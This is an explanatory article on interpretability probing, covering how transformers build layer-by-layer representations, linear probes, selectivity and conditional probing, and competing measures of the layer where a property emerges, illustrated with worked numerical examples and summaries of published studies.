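# Where semantic information emerges across the layers of a transformer, and how much the embedding layer already holds

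## Tokens, embeddings, layers and probes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns a text into vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, and revises them layer by layer. The numbers aren't labeled, so to find out what information they hold, researchers train a small classifier on the vectors from one layer and check whether it can predict some property of the text, such as the tense of a verb or the sentiment of a review. Repeating the test at every layer shows where in the network the classifier first succeeds.

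Suppose a model receives the sentence "The film was not good". Before any layer has run, the vector for "good" is the one the model stores for that word, so it is the same as in "The film was good". A classifier might learn from this vector that the word usually expresses praise, but not that the writer has negated it, because the vector doesn't yet contain any information about "not". The stored vector for "film" is likewise the same whether the word means a movie or a film of oil on water. Some layer has to combine "not" with "good" before a vector can encode that the review is unfavourable. We have to ask separately for each property how much the stored vectors already supply and how much the layers add.

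### From text to layer 0

Before text reaches the network, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. The usual methods build the vocabulary from frequent strings of characters, so "The film was not good" typically becomes five tokens, one per word, while a rarer word such as "Ouagadougou" is split into several pieces. The early layers then have to combine these pieces, a process called detokenisation.

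A single dictionary word can also have several separate tokens. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, worked with the vocabulary of RoBERTa-base, a widely used open model with 50,265 tokens. It has one entry for "yeah" after a space, another for "Yeah" after a space, and a third for "Yeah" with no space before it. These enter the network as three unrelated numbers.

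The embedding table turns the numbers into vectors. It is a matrix $E$ with one row per token in the vocabulary and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the model, and the network simply looks up the row it needs. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the starting vector is

$$x_i^0 = E[t_i].$$

RoBERTa-base has a width of 768, so its embedding table holds about 38.6 million numbers. Shravan (2026) calculates in *Kronecker Embeddings* that a vocabulary of 130,000 and a width of 4,096 bring the count to more than 500 million. Training adjusts the rows of the table together with every other weight in the model. After training, the rows are fixed, and a token gets the same row in every sentence, so this vector is called a static embedding.

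A lookup alone loses the order of the words, and attention, the mechanism that later connects them, has no built-in sense of order. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, solved this by adding a second vector $p_i$ that depends only on the position:

$$x_i^0 = E[t_i] + p_i.$$

"Attention Is All You Need" built the position vector $p_i$ from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. BERT and GPT-2 also add a position vector at this point, but they learn its values in training. Many newer models, including the Llama family, add no position vector and instead encode position inside attention, by rotating the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position. In those models, layer 0 is only the embedding lookup and contains no information about word order.

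### What a layer does

Each position now has a vector of length $d$, and a layer never replaces it. The layer computes something, adds the result to the vector, and passes the sum on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A layer updates it in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write for layer $l$ and position $i$ roughly as

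$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}),$$
$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

(Current models also rescale the vector before each step, which the formulas leave out.) Because every step is an addition, the vector at layer 20 is the original embedding plus everything twenty layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. A classifier that succeeds at layer 20 may therefore be using information that has been there since layer 0, and only a comparison with the earlier layers can show whether it is.

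Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side, eight per layer in the original transformer. For a position $i$, a head scores every position $j$ it has access to. It multiplies $x_i$ by one learned matrix to get a "query", multiplies $x_j$ by another to get a "key", and takes the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, each passed through a further learned matrix:

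$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ determine which positions information comes from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what part of it is copied. If a head gives "not" a large weight at the position of "good", it adds a transformed copy of the vector for "not" to the residual stream at "good". The vector at "good" is then a contextual representation, one that depends on the surrounding text.

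The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network), transforms the vector at a single position:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

The first matrix maps the vector to a longer one, from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer. The non-linear function $g$ then acts on each number separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original length. The MLP uses the same matrices at every position and processes each position independently. So the MLP at "good" can turn a mixture of "good" and "not" into something closer to "bad", but only if attention has already added information from "not" to the vector at "good".

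Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which a token's embedding goes straight to the output matrix that converts it into scores for the next token. Because nothing carries information between positions, the model can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it makes the same prediction after "not good" as after "very good".

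### Encoders and decoders

The positions a head can attend to depend on the kind of transformer. Vaswani and colleagues designed their transformer for translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation one token at a time. Most later models keep only the encoder or only the decoder.

GPT, Llama and nearly all chatbots are decoders, which learn by predicting the next token. This would be trivial if that token were visible, so a mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity and its weight to zero. The sum at position $i$ then covers only positions up to $i$. At "film", a decoder can use only "The" and "film", so in every layer, the vector there is identical whether the sentence continues "was not good" or "was a triumph". Only the last position's sum covers the whole text, so a decoder can represent a property of the whole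 text only there.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder. As Li (2022) describes in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, GPT is trained to predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT is trained to fill in blanked-out words from the context on both sides. Every position in BERT can draw on every other, so after one layer the vector at "film" may already carry information from "good". BERT also places a classification token, CLS, at the start of each input. CLS does not represent a word, but attention can gather information about the whole text at its position. Much of the early layer-by-layer research used BERT, and its results for a word in mid-sentence do not transfer directly to decoders, where the vector for that word can draw only on the context before it.

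### The linear probe

The standard instrument for reading the vectors is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed it on image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer that one can insert at many points without disturbing the thing it measures. Given a vector $h^l$ from layer $l$, the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h^l + b),$$

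a probability for each class. $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and training changes only these while the model stays frozen. With two classes, say favourable and unfavourable reviews, the probe comes down to one direction $w$ in the vector space: it calculates $w \cdot h^l + b$ and answers "favourable" if the result is above zero. For a numerical property such as latitude, the same expression without the softmax gives the prediction directly, and the probe is a linear regression.

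Researchers typically run a few thousand labelled texts through the model, save the vectors at every layer, and fit a separate probe for each layer on part of the data. They then score each probe on the rest. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, uses this method, with a strictly separate test set for each probe. To interpret a raw score, researchers also need a baseline and a check on how much the probe could have learned by itself (its selectivity).

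A probe takes one vector, and a text has as many vectors as tokens. Researchers who probe whole texts usually deal with this in one of two ways, taking the vector at the last token or averaging over all $n$ tokens:

$$h^l = x_n^l \qquad \text{or} \qquad h^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^l.$$

For encoders, the CLS vector is a third option. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, use CLS for BERT-style models and the last token for decoders, and they also use averages. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, average only the content tokens and leave out special tokens.

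This choice, often called pooling, matters most at the bottom of the network. At layer 0, the last-token vector represents only the last token, so if every review in a dataset ends with a full stop, every review has the same vector. The CLS vector at layer 0 is the same for all texts. In both cases, the probe's accuracy curve starts at chance, whatever the embedding table contains. The average at layer 0, or input mean, gives the probe much more information because every word of the text contributes to it.

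Even so, the input mean limits what a linear probe can do. The probe's output is an average of per-token scores, and a token's score does not depend on its neighbours. The probe must score "good" higher than "bad" to rank "The film was good" above "The film was bad", but it must score "bad" higher than "good" to rank "The film was not bad" above "The film was not good". It cannot do both, so no linear probe on the input mean classifies all four sentences correctly. Adding position vectors does not help, because they contribute equally to both sentences in each pair.

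### Counting the layers

"Layer 0" means different things in different papers. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), which probes for the number of tokens a model has left to write, layer 0 is the output of the embedding table and layer $L$ is the final state. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) also uses layer 0 for the embedding. Odonnat and colleagues instead number the blocks from zero, where a block is one attention step and one MLP, so their layer 0 is the first full block and already includes one attention step.

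The two schemes differ by only one, but "readable at layer 0" means "readable without any context" under the first and allows for context under the second. Depths given as percentages are ambiguous in the same way. Odonnat and colleagues multiply the percentage by the number of blocks minus one and round down, so 60% of a 12-block model is their layer 6, which is the seventh block. They also take readings at eight points inside each block, some of which are intermediate results that have not yet been added to the residual stream.

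From here on, layer 0 is the embedding layer, and layer $l$ is the residual stream after the $l$-th block. Layer 0 includes the position vector in models that add one there. A 12-block model such as BERT-base has 13 layers to probe, numbered 0 to 12. We add one to layer numbers from studies that call the first block layer 0.

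## What it means for a property to be decodable at a layer

A model computes every layer from the text and its own fixed weights. Nothing else about the text enters on the way up, so a deep layer cannot hold more about a property than the text does. Write $S$ for the text and $T$ for the property, for instance whether a review is favourable. The mutual information

$$I(T;S) = H(T) - H(T \mid S)$$

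is the number of bits by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the property. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty beforehand, and $H(T \mid S)$ is what remains. By the data-processing inequality, a computation on $S$ can preserve this quantity or lower it, but never raise it. If $X^l$ stands for the vectors at all positions of layer $l$, in order, then

$$I(T;X^l) \le I(T;X^0) \le I(T;S).$$

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to probing. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the layers lose nothing and BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the vectors are unique, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoders in *Language Models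 are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that if training starts from random weights and uses ordinary gradient descent, two different prompts have zero probability of giving the same vector at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and coarse rounding can break the guarantee.

The result also covers facts that the text doesn't state. The name "Ouagadougou" picks out one city, and that city has one latitude, so the name already has full mutual information with the latitude. Someone who has never seen a map still can't work out the latitude from the name. Mutual information doesn't account for the effort that decoding takes, so an encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain version does, an example from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in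 *Conditional probing*. The effort can be large for language models too. To recover a prompt from its vectors, Nikolaou and colleagues go through the positions in order and run candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats the same problem as one with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

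Information about the property is nearly always present, at layer 0 as much as at layer 20. If a probe's score still rises with depth, the model has either moved information to the position the probe reads or put it into a form the probe can use.

### Moving information and reformatting it

The inequality limits the information in all positions together, not in the single vector that a probe usually reads. After attention brings information about "not" to the position of "good", the vector there holds more information about the sentiment than it did at layer 0, although the layer as a whole holds no more.

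Averaging the vectors across positions creates a similar gap because it discards their order. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same tokens, so their input vectors have the same mean, and no probe can tell from that mean who chased whom. After one block, the vector at "dog" depends on the words around it, and the two means differ.

Information can be reformatted without moving between positions. Suppose attention has already collected everything at one position, and the vector there contains two numbers. The first, $a$, is $+1$ for "good" and $-1$ for "bad". The second, $b$, is $+1$ without a negation and $-1$ with one. The review is favourable when the two signs agree, as in "good" or "not bad". The pair $(a,b)$ fully determines whether the review is favourable, but no straight line separates the two favourable combinations from the two unfavourable ones.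 A linear probe trained on equal numbers of all four combinations learns to give a 50% probability of "favourable" every time.

The MLP can fix this by adding a third number, $c = |a+b|$. It needs two hidden units, one computing $g(a+b)$ and the other $g(-a-b)$, where $g$ sets negative values to zero. $c$ equals 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe that checks whether $c$ exceeds 1 is always right. Since $c$ can be computed from $a$ and $b$, the vector holds no more information than before.

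In a real model, both happen within one block, so a probe on the residual stream after the block measures only their combined effect. Measurements inside the block, such as those Odonnat and colleagues took, can partly separate the two.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is doing the reading. One first fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about $T$ given a representation $R$ is then the average log-loss of the best predictor in the family, and the $\mathcal{V}$-information is the amount by which $R$ reduces it:

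$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](T)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information is the same as mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, the pair $(a,b)$ has 0 bits of $\mathcal{V}$-information about the sentiment, and the triple $(a,b,c)$ has 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. Computation can therefore create $\mathcal{V}$-information, though the data-processing inequality prevents it from creating mutual information. These results are consistent because the computation only makes existing information more usable, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains.

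A linear probe's loss on held-out data estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ for the linear family. A property is linearly decodable at a layer if a linear probe trained on that layer's vectors predicts it on held-out examples better than a stated baseline. Decodability describes how easily the property can be read from the vectors, and determining whether the model uses the property requires interventions. A high score can mislead even about how easily the property can be read, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

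### When the probe learns the task itself

With enough weights of its own, a probe can learn a task from the labelled examples and need little from the layer beyond a way to tell the words apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how far this goes. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and assigned it to every occurrence of that word. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only score well by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

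$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent network that came shortly before BERT and has two contextual layers above a static one. The scores for the first contextual layer, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
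| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could also memorise nearly all the random ones. It often mislabelled words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP learned this distinction itself by combining two separate cues, the final "s" and the signs of a proper noun. Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units restored much of the selectivity, while dropout, the usual method for restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

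Linear probes can also miss information. In a test of finding the word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.3% accuracy and the simpler bilinear probe 89.0%, so some of ELMo's information about sentence structure was probably in a non-linear form. But the MLP also scored 93.0% on the matching control task, which makes its advantage hard to interpret.

Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This is probably because the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so the probe can more easily identify individual words there and rely on them.

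Pimentel and colleagues reject this approach and argue that researchers should always use the best probe they can train. In information-theoretic terms, they argue, a probe that learns the task is the same thing as a representation that contains the answer. They add that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that a plain lookup table is the ideal solver for a control task. Their argument is sound if the aim is to measure how much information a representation contains. But by their own theorem, that amount is the same in the vectors as in the sentence, so it can't be used to compare layers. Comparing layers requires a limited family of probes, and control tasks help to check that the family is limited enough. Pimentel and colleagues themselves end by recommending that the field study how easily information can be extracted.

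Later studies have adapted the control to their own data. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them, and shuffled the ratings among the words to get their control score:

$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the ratings that the probe explains, and it is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the mean. The shuffled scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity is the raw $R^2$ minus the shuffled score, so a raw $R^2$ of 0.40 with a shuffled score of −0.10 gives a selectivity of 0.50. This control checks for something different from Hewitt and Liang's. Each word has a single rating and the test words are new to the probe, so it can't gain by memorising. The shuffled score measures how badly the probe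 overfits to noise, and the two kinds of selectivity are not comparable in size.

The right control depends on which shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when the researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As one control, the researchers shuffle the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

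### When the words give the answer away

Selectivity is a check on the probe, and it can't show that the layers have contributed anything. High selectivity may well be a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) holds, but a static embedding can encode the property too. For example, "the" is a determiner in practically every sentence, so a probe can learn this without context.

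The remedy is to train the same kind of probe on an input that has the words but no context, such as a count of the words in the text or the static embeddings at layer 0, and to subtract its score. With $B$ for the baseline input and $X^l$ now for whichever vector the probe reads at layer $l$, this plain comparison is

$$\text{Perf}(X^l) - \text{Perf}(B).$$

For some properties, little remains after the subtraction. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.23, so context contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Grammatical relation labels depend more on the sentence, and BERT did better on them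 in every language, but its largest lead was 12%, again in English.

In Turkish, BERT did worse on parts of speech than fastText, by 0.13 bits. BERT's vectors can't have less mutual information with parts of speech than fastText's, because the word can be recovered from its contextual vector. About 38,000 training words were not enough for the probe to learn to extract that information. Even with deep MLPs chosen to extract as much as possible, the experiment partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

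### When a layer adds something but has dropped word identity

Subtracting a baseline can also understate what a layer encodes. In an invented example with 1,000 words to tag, the word alone determines the tag for 900, and the other 100 are ambiguous, like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe on the static embeddings gets the 900 right and guesses 60 of the ambiguous ones correctly, for a total of 960. At some deep layer the model has resolved all 100 ambiguous words, but individual words have become harder to recognise, so the probe gets only 800 of the easy ones and its total is 900. Subtracting the baseline gives −6 points, which suggests that the layer is worse than no context at all, although the probe there correctly tags 40 ambiguous words that the embedding probe got wrong.

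Hewitt and colleagues solve this with conditional probing, which gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline vector joined to the layer's vector, and the other receives the baseline joined to a row of zeros, so that both have the same input length:

$$\text{Perf}([B; X^l]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

In the invented case, a probe with both vectors can take the easy words from the embeddings and the ambiguous ones from the deep layer. It gets all 1,000 right, and the layer's contribution is +4 points. If one measures performance by log-loss, the difference is an estimate of the conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information,

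$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X^l \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, X^l).$$

The conditional comparison minus the plain one is $\text{Perf}([B;X^l]) - \text{Perf}(X^l)$, which measures what a probe can read from the baseline but not from the layer. Apart from estimation error, this difference is never negative, because a probe can ignore an input it doesn't need. It tends to be largest at deep layers, where word identity is hardest to read, so conditional probing gives those layers higher scores than the plain comparison does.

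Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods with linear probes, using the static layer as the baseline. On ELMo, the plain comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from lost word identity. In RoBERTa-base, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers under the plain comparison, but conditional probing showed that the information the static layer could not supply remained decodable in much deeper layers. The correction was smaller for grammatical relations and did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment. It therefore matters most for properties that the word alone usually determines.

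### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The size of a gain depends on how much there was to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from some restricted input $O$ that the researcher declares in advance, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input $I$. For a numerical property, each is the share of the variance in $T$ that the best prediction accounts for. With $\hat{T}_O$ for the expected value of $T$ given $O$, and $\hat{T}_I$ for its expected value given $I$,

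$$\rho_O^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{T}_O)}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{T}_I)}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

The headroom is the gap between them. If the probe's own score on the hidden states is $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

For categorical properties, accuracy replaces $R^2$. The data-processing inequality means no layer can exceed the true ceiling, but a probe can score below the floor, which makes $U_H$ negative.

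In a hypothetical sentiment task, chance is 0.50, a probe on the embedding layer scores 0.70, a probe on the best layer scores 0.92, and the ceiling is 0.95. The best layer scores 0.42 above chance, but 0.20 of that was available before any block had run. The blocks add the remaining 0.22, which is 88% of the 0.25 gap between the embedding layer's score and the ceiling.

Now suppose the embedding layer had scored 0.90. The best layer would still score 0.92, but the gain would be 0.02 out of a possible 0.05, or 40%. That percentage would also be unreliable, because with 1,000 test reviews the standard error of a 0.92 accuracy is about 0.009, which is 17% of the 0.05 headroom but less than 4% of the larger one.

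Garg shows why the ceiling matters using small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, a task simple enough that he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. When he changed the distribution of the data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the headroom between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower $R^2$ does not show that the model's representation deteriorated. The gain from conditional probing roughly halved in the same test because it does not adjust for the ceiling. The same problem arises in any comparison of two properties, since one may be less predictable from the text than the other.

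Garg then computed floors for four well-known probing studies. In three of them the restricted input was a count of short character sequences, in some cases with words and word pairs, and the fourth used summaries of game moves. Both kinds of floor need no language model. These are some of the results, with $R^2$ for places and dates and accuracy for the rest:

| Property | Floor | Published or repeated probe | Share of headroom |
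|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location, places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Location, places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Date, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Date, news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |
| Othello board, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board, mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
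| Age of the user | 0.98 | 0.98 | too little headroom |

The places and dates come from Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 study of Llama-2, and the scores are for its 70-billion-parameter version. Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount about where a place is, but the model adds a lot to that for places across the world or the US. It adds almost nothing measurable in New York City, where names often include a borough or a number. The 7-billion-parameter model's score there, 0.22, was lower than the score from spelling alone.

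In Othello, each move can flip discs that are already on the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of moves and probed it for the state of each square. Garg's floor predicts that state using only who placed each disc and when, ignoring flips. A linear probe for black, white or empty did worse than this floor, and even a non-linear probe, which scored 0.89, recovered only 45% of the headroom above it. When the labels were relative to the player about to move, a linear probe recovered 92%. Both sets of labels describe the same board, so the difference lies in how the model stores it.

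Marks and Tegmark's truth probes show how much the test data matter. On statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, Garg's classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99 from the wording alone, so a good probe score on those statements means little. But when Garg trained the classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it dropped to chance, while Marks and Tegmark had reported 0.97 for probes that made the same transfer.

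In the fourth study, Chen and colleagues predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden states with 94% to 98% accuracy. Predicting them from the wording of the conversations gave 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the text contained the cues by design. These accuracies therefore can't establish that the chatbot's model represents its user, though it may still do so.

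The percentages are approximate. Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling outside Othello and set it to 1, which makes the percentages too low. A better text-only classifier would raise the floors and lower the percentages further. The floors also measure something slightly different from a probe on layer 0, because a character count contains no knowledge of the world, while training has already shaped every row of the embedding table. The embedding layer is the more direct floor for measuring what the layers add.

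## What counts as the layer where a property emerges

Training a separate probe on each layer gives a curve of scores. To compare two properties or two models, researchers usually reduce each curve to a single layer and say that the property emerges there. They use several rules for choosing that layer, and different rules can give widely different results for the same curve.

The scores below are invented. They describe a model with eight blocks and a property with two equally common classes, so chance is 0.50.

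| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

### Five measures on one curve

The score at layer $l$ is $s_l$, the baseline is $b$, and the best and worst scores on the curve are $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$.

| Measure | Definition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First layer above the baseline | smallest $l$ with $s_l > b$ | 0 |
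| Largest single-step gain | the $l \ge 1$ with the largest $s_l - s_{l-1}$ | 1 |
| First layer within 95% of the best | smallest $l$ with $s_l \ge 0.95\, s_{\max}$ | 4 |
| Best layer | the $l$ with $s_l = s_{\max}$ | 5 |
| Centre of mass | $\sum_l l\,(s_l - s_{\min}) \,/\, \sum_l (s_l - s_{\min})$ | 4.9 |

The first layer above the baseline is the earliest one where a probe can read anything about the property. Which layer that is depends on the baseline. The invented curve beats chance at layer 0, but if the baseline is the layer-0 score of 0.70, the first layer above it is layer 1. The choice of layer also depends on the statistical test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicts from a prompt whether a 70-billion-parameter model's answer will derail. The probe scored 0.63 at layer 0, against 0.50 for chance. It beat probes trained on shuffled labels at every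 layer from 4 onward, but it beat all 200 shuffled runs only from layer 16 onward.

This measure can also depend on which vector the probe reads. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), probes for concepts such as ambition in Llama-3-8B scored close to chance at layer 0 and well above it at every later layer when they read the vector of a text's last token. When the probe for ambition read the average of all the tokens' vectors instead, it reached 87% at layer 0.

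The largest single-step gain identifies the block that adds the most. The "belief point" in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the depth at which a model's representation of a concept consolidates, is a related notion. The largest gain suits curves with one steep rise. On the invented curve it picks layer 1, where the score rises by 0.10, and misses the second rise of 0.06 at layer 4. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold instead. Its "jumping point" is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, which is again layer 1 here. A curve that starts above 0.91 can't have a jumping point, because accuracy can't exceed 1.

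The 95% rule finds the earliest layer that is nearly as good as the best one, which is useful for reading a property without running the rest of the model. But the cutoff is a convention, and the answer depends on it. On the invented curve, a cutoff of 85% gives layer 1, 90% gives layer 3, 95% gives layer 4, and 99% gives layer 5. The rule also counts information already in the embedding layer. If layer 0 had scored 0.88, it would have passed the 95% threshold of 0.874 before any block had run. Applying the rule only to the gain over layer 0 avoids this, and it moves the answer on the original curve from layer 4 to layer 5.

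Jin and colleagues define a related measure, the "converging point", as the last layer where accuracy differs by less than 3% from the layer before. On the invented curve this is layer 7, two layers past the peak. Taken literally, the definition puts the converging point of a flat curve at its final layer, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that tasks whose accuracy changes little converge early.

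The best layer is the natural choice for building a classifier on top of a model, but it is a poor guide to where the information came from. On the invented curve, the best layer is layer 5, where a probe scores only 0.02 higher than at layer 4.

The centre of mass uses the whole curve, so an error in one layer's score moves it only slightly. Tikhomirova and Wulff reported it alongside the best layer. They computed it from selectivity and divided the layer number by the number of blocks, which would turn 4.9 into 0.61. The centre of mass describes where the score is high, which may be far from where it rises. Suppose a score jumps from 0.70 to 0.90 at layer 1 and stays there through layer 8. The whole increase comes from the first block, but the centre of mass is 4.5. A decline in the last layers also moves it towards the input, even if the property becomes readable at the same layer as before.

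All five answers describe the invented curve correctly. "The property emerges at layer 4" is therefore ambiguous unless the author names the measure and, for the first measure, the baseline.

### Measuring gains instead of peaks

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, ran into this disagreement in an early study of BERT. They used two measures. For one, they gave a single probe a weighted average of all the layers and let it learn the weights. The average layer number under those weights is the "centre of gravity". For the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. If $\Delta_l$ is the improvement from adding layer $l$, the "expected layer" is

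$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l}.$$

The sums start at layer 1, so examples that the probe can already solve from the embeddings don't count. In the 24-block BERT-large, the learned weights were concentrated on layers 9 to 20, but for many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to shallow cues, which are enough for most examples, and suggest that later layers resolve the harder ones.

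Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argued that a property belongs where the model gains the information, and not where the most information has accumulated. Subtracting the layer-0 score from every layer isn't enough for this. It lowers the whole curve by the same amount and leaves the peak where it was. They compared each layer with the one before it:

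$$\text{Acc}(X^l) - \text{Acc}(X^{l-1}).$$

This is the local baselined gain. A layer may also add new information while losing some of the old, and the two can cancel out. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore adapted the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, with the previous layer in place of the embedding layer as the baseline. Their local conditional gain is

$$G_l = \text{Acc}([X^l; X^{l-1}]) - \text{Acc}(X^{l-1}).$$

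To compare tasks with different overall scores, they set negative gains to zero and divided each gain by the total. They call the result emergent information:

$$\text{EMI}_l = \frac{\max(0, G_l)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \max(0, G_k)}.$$

For the invented curve, only the version without conditioning can be calculated. The positive gains add up to 0.22, of which layer 1 contributes 45%, layer 4 contributes 27%, and layers 2, 3 and 5 contribute 9% each. The calculation leaves out the 0.70 that the embedding layer already provides.

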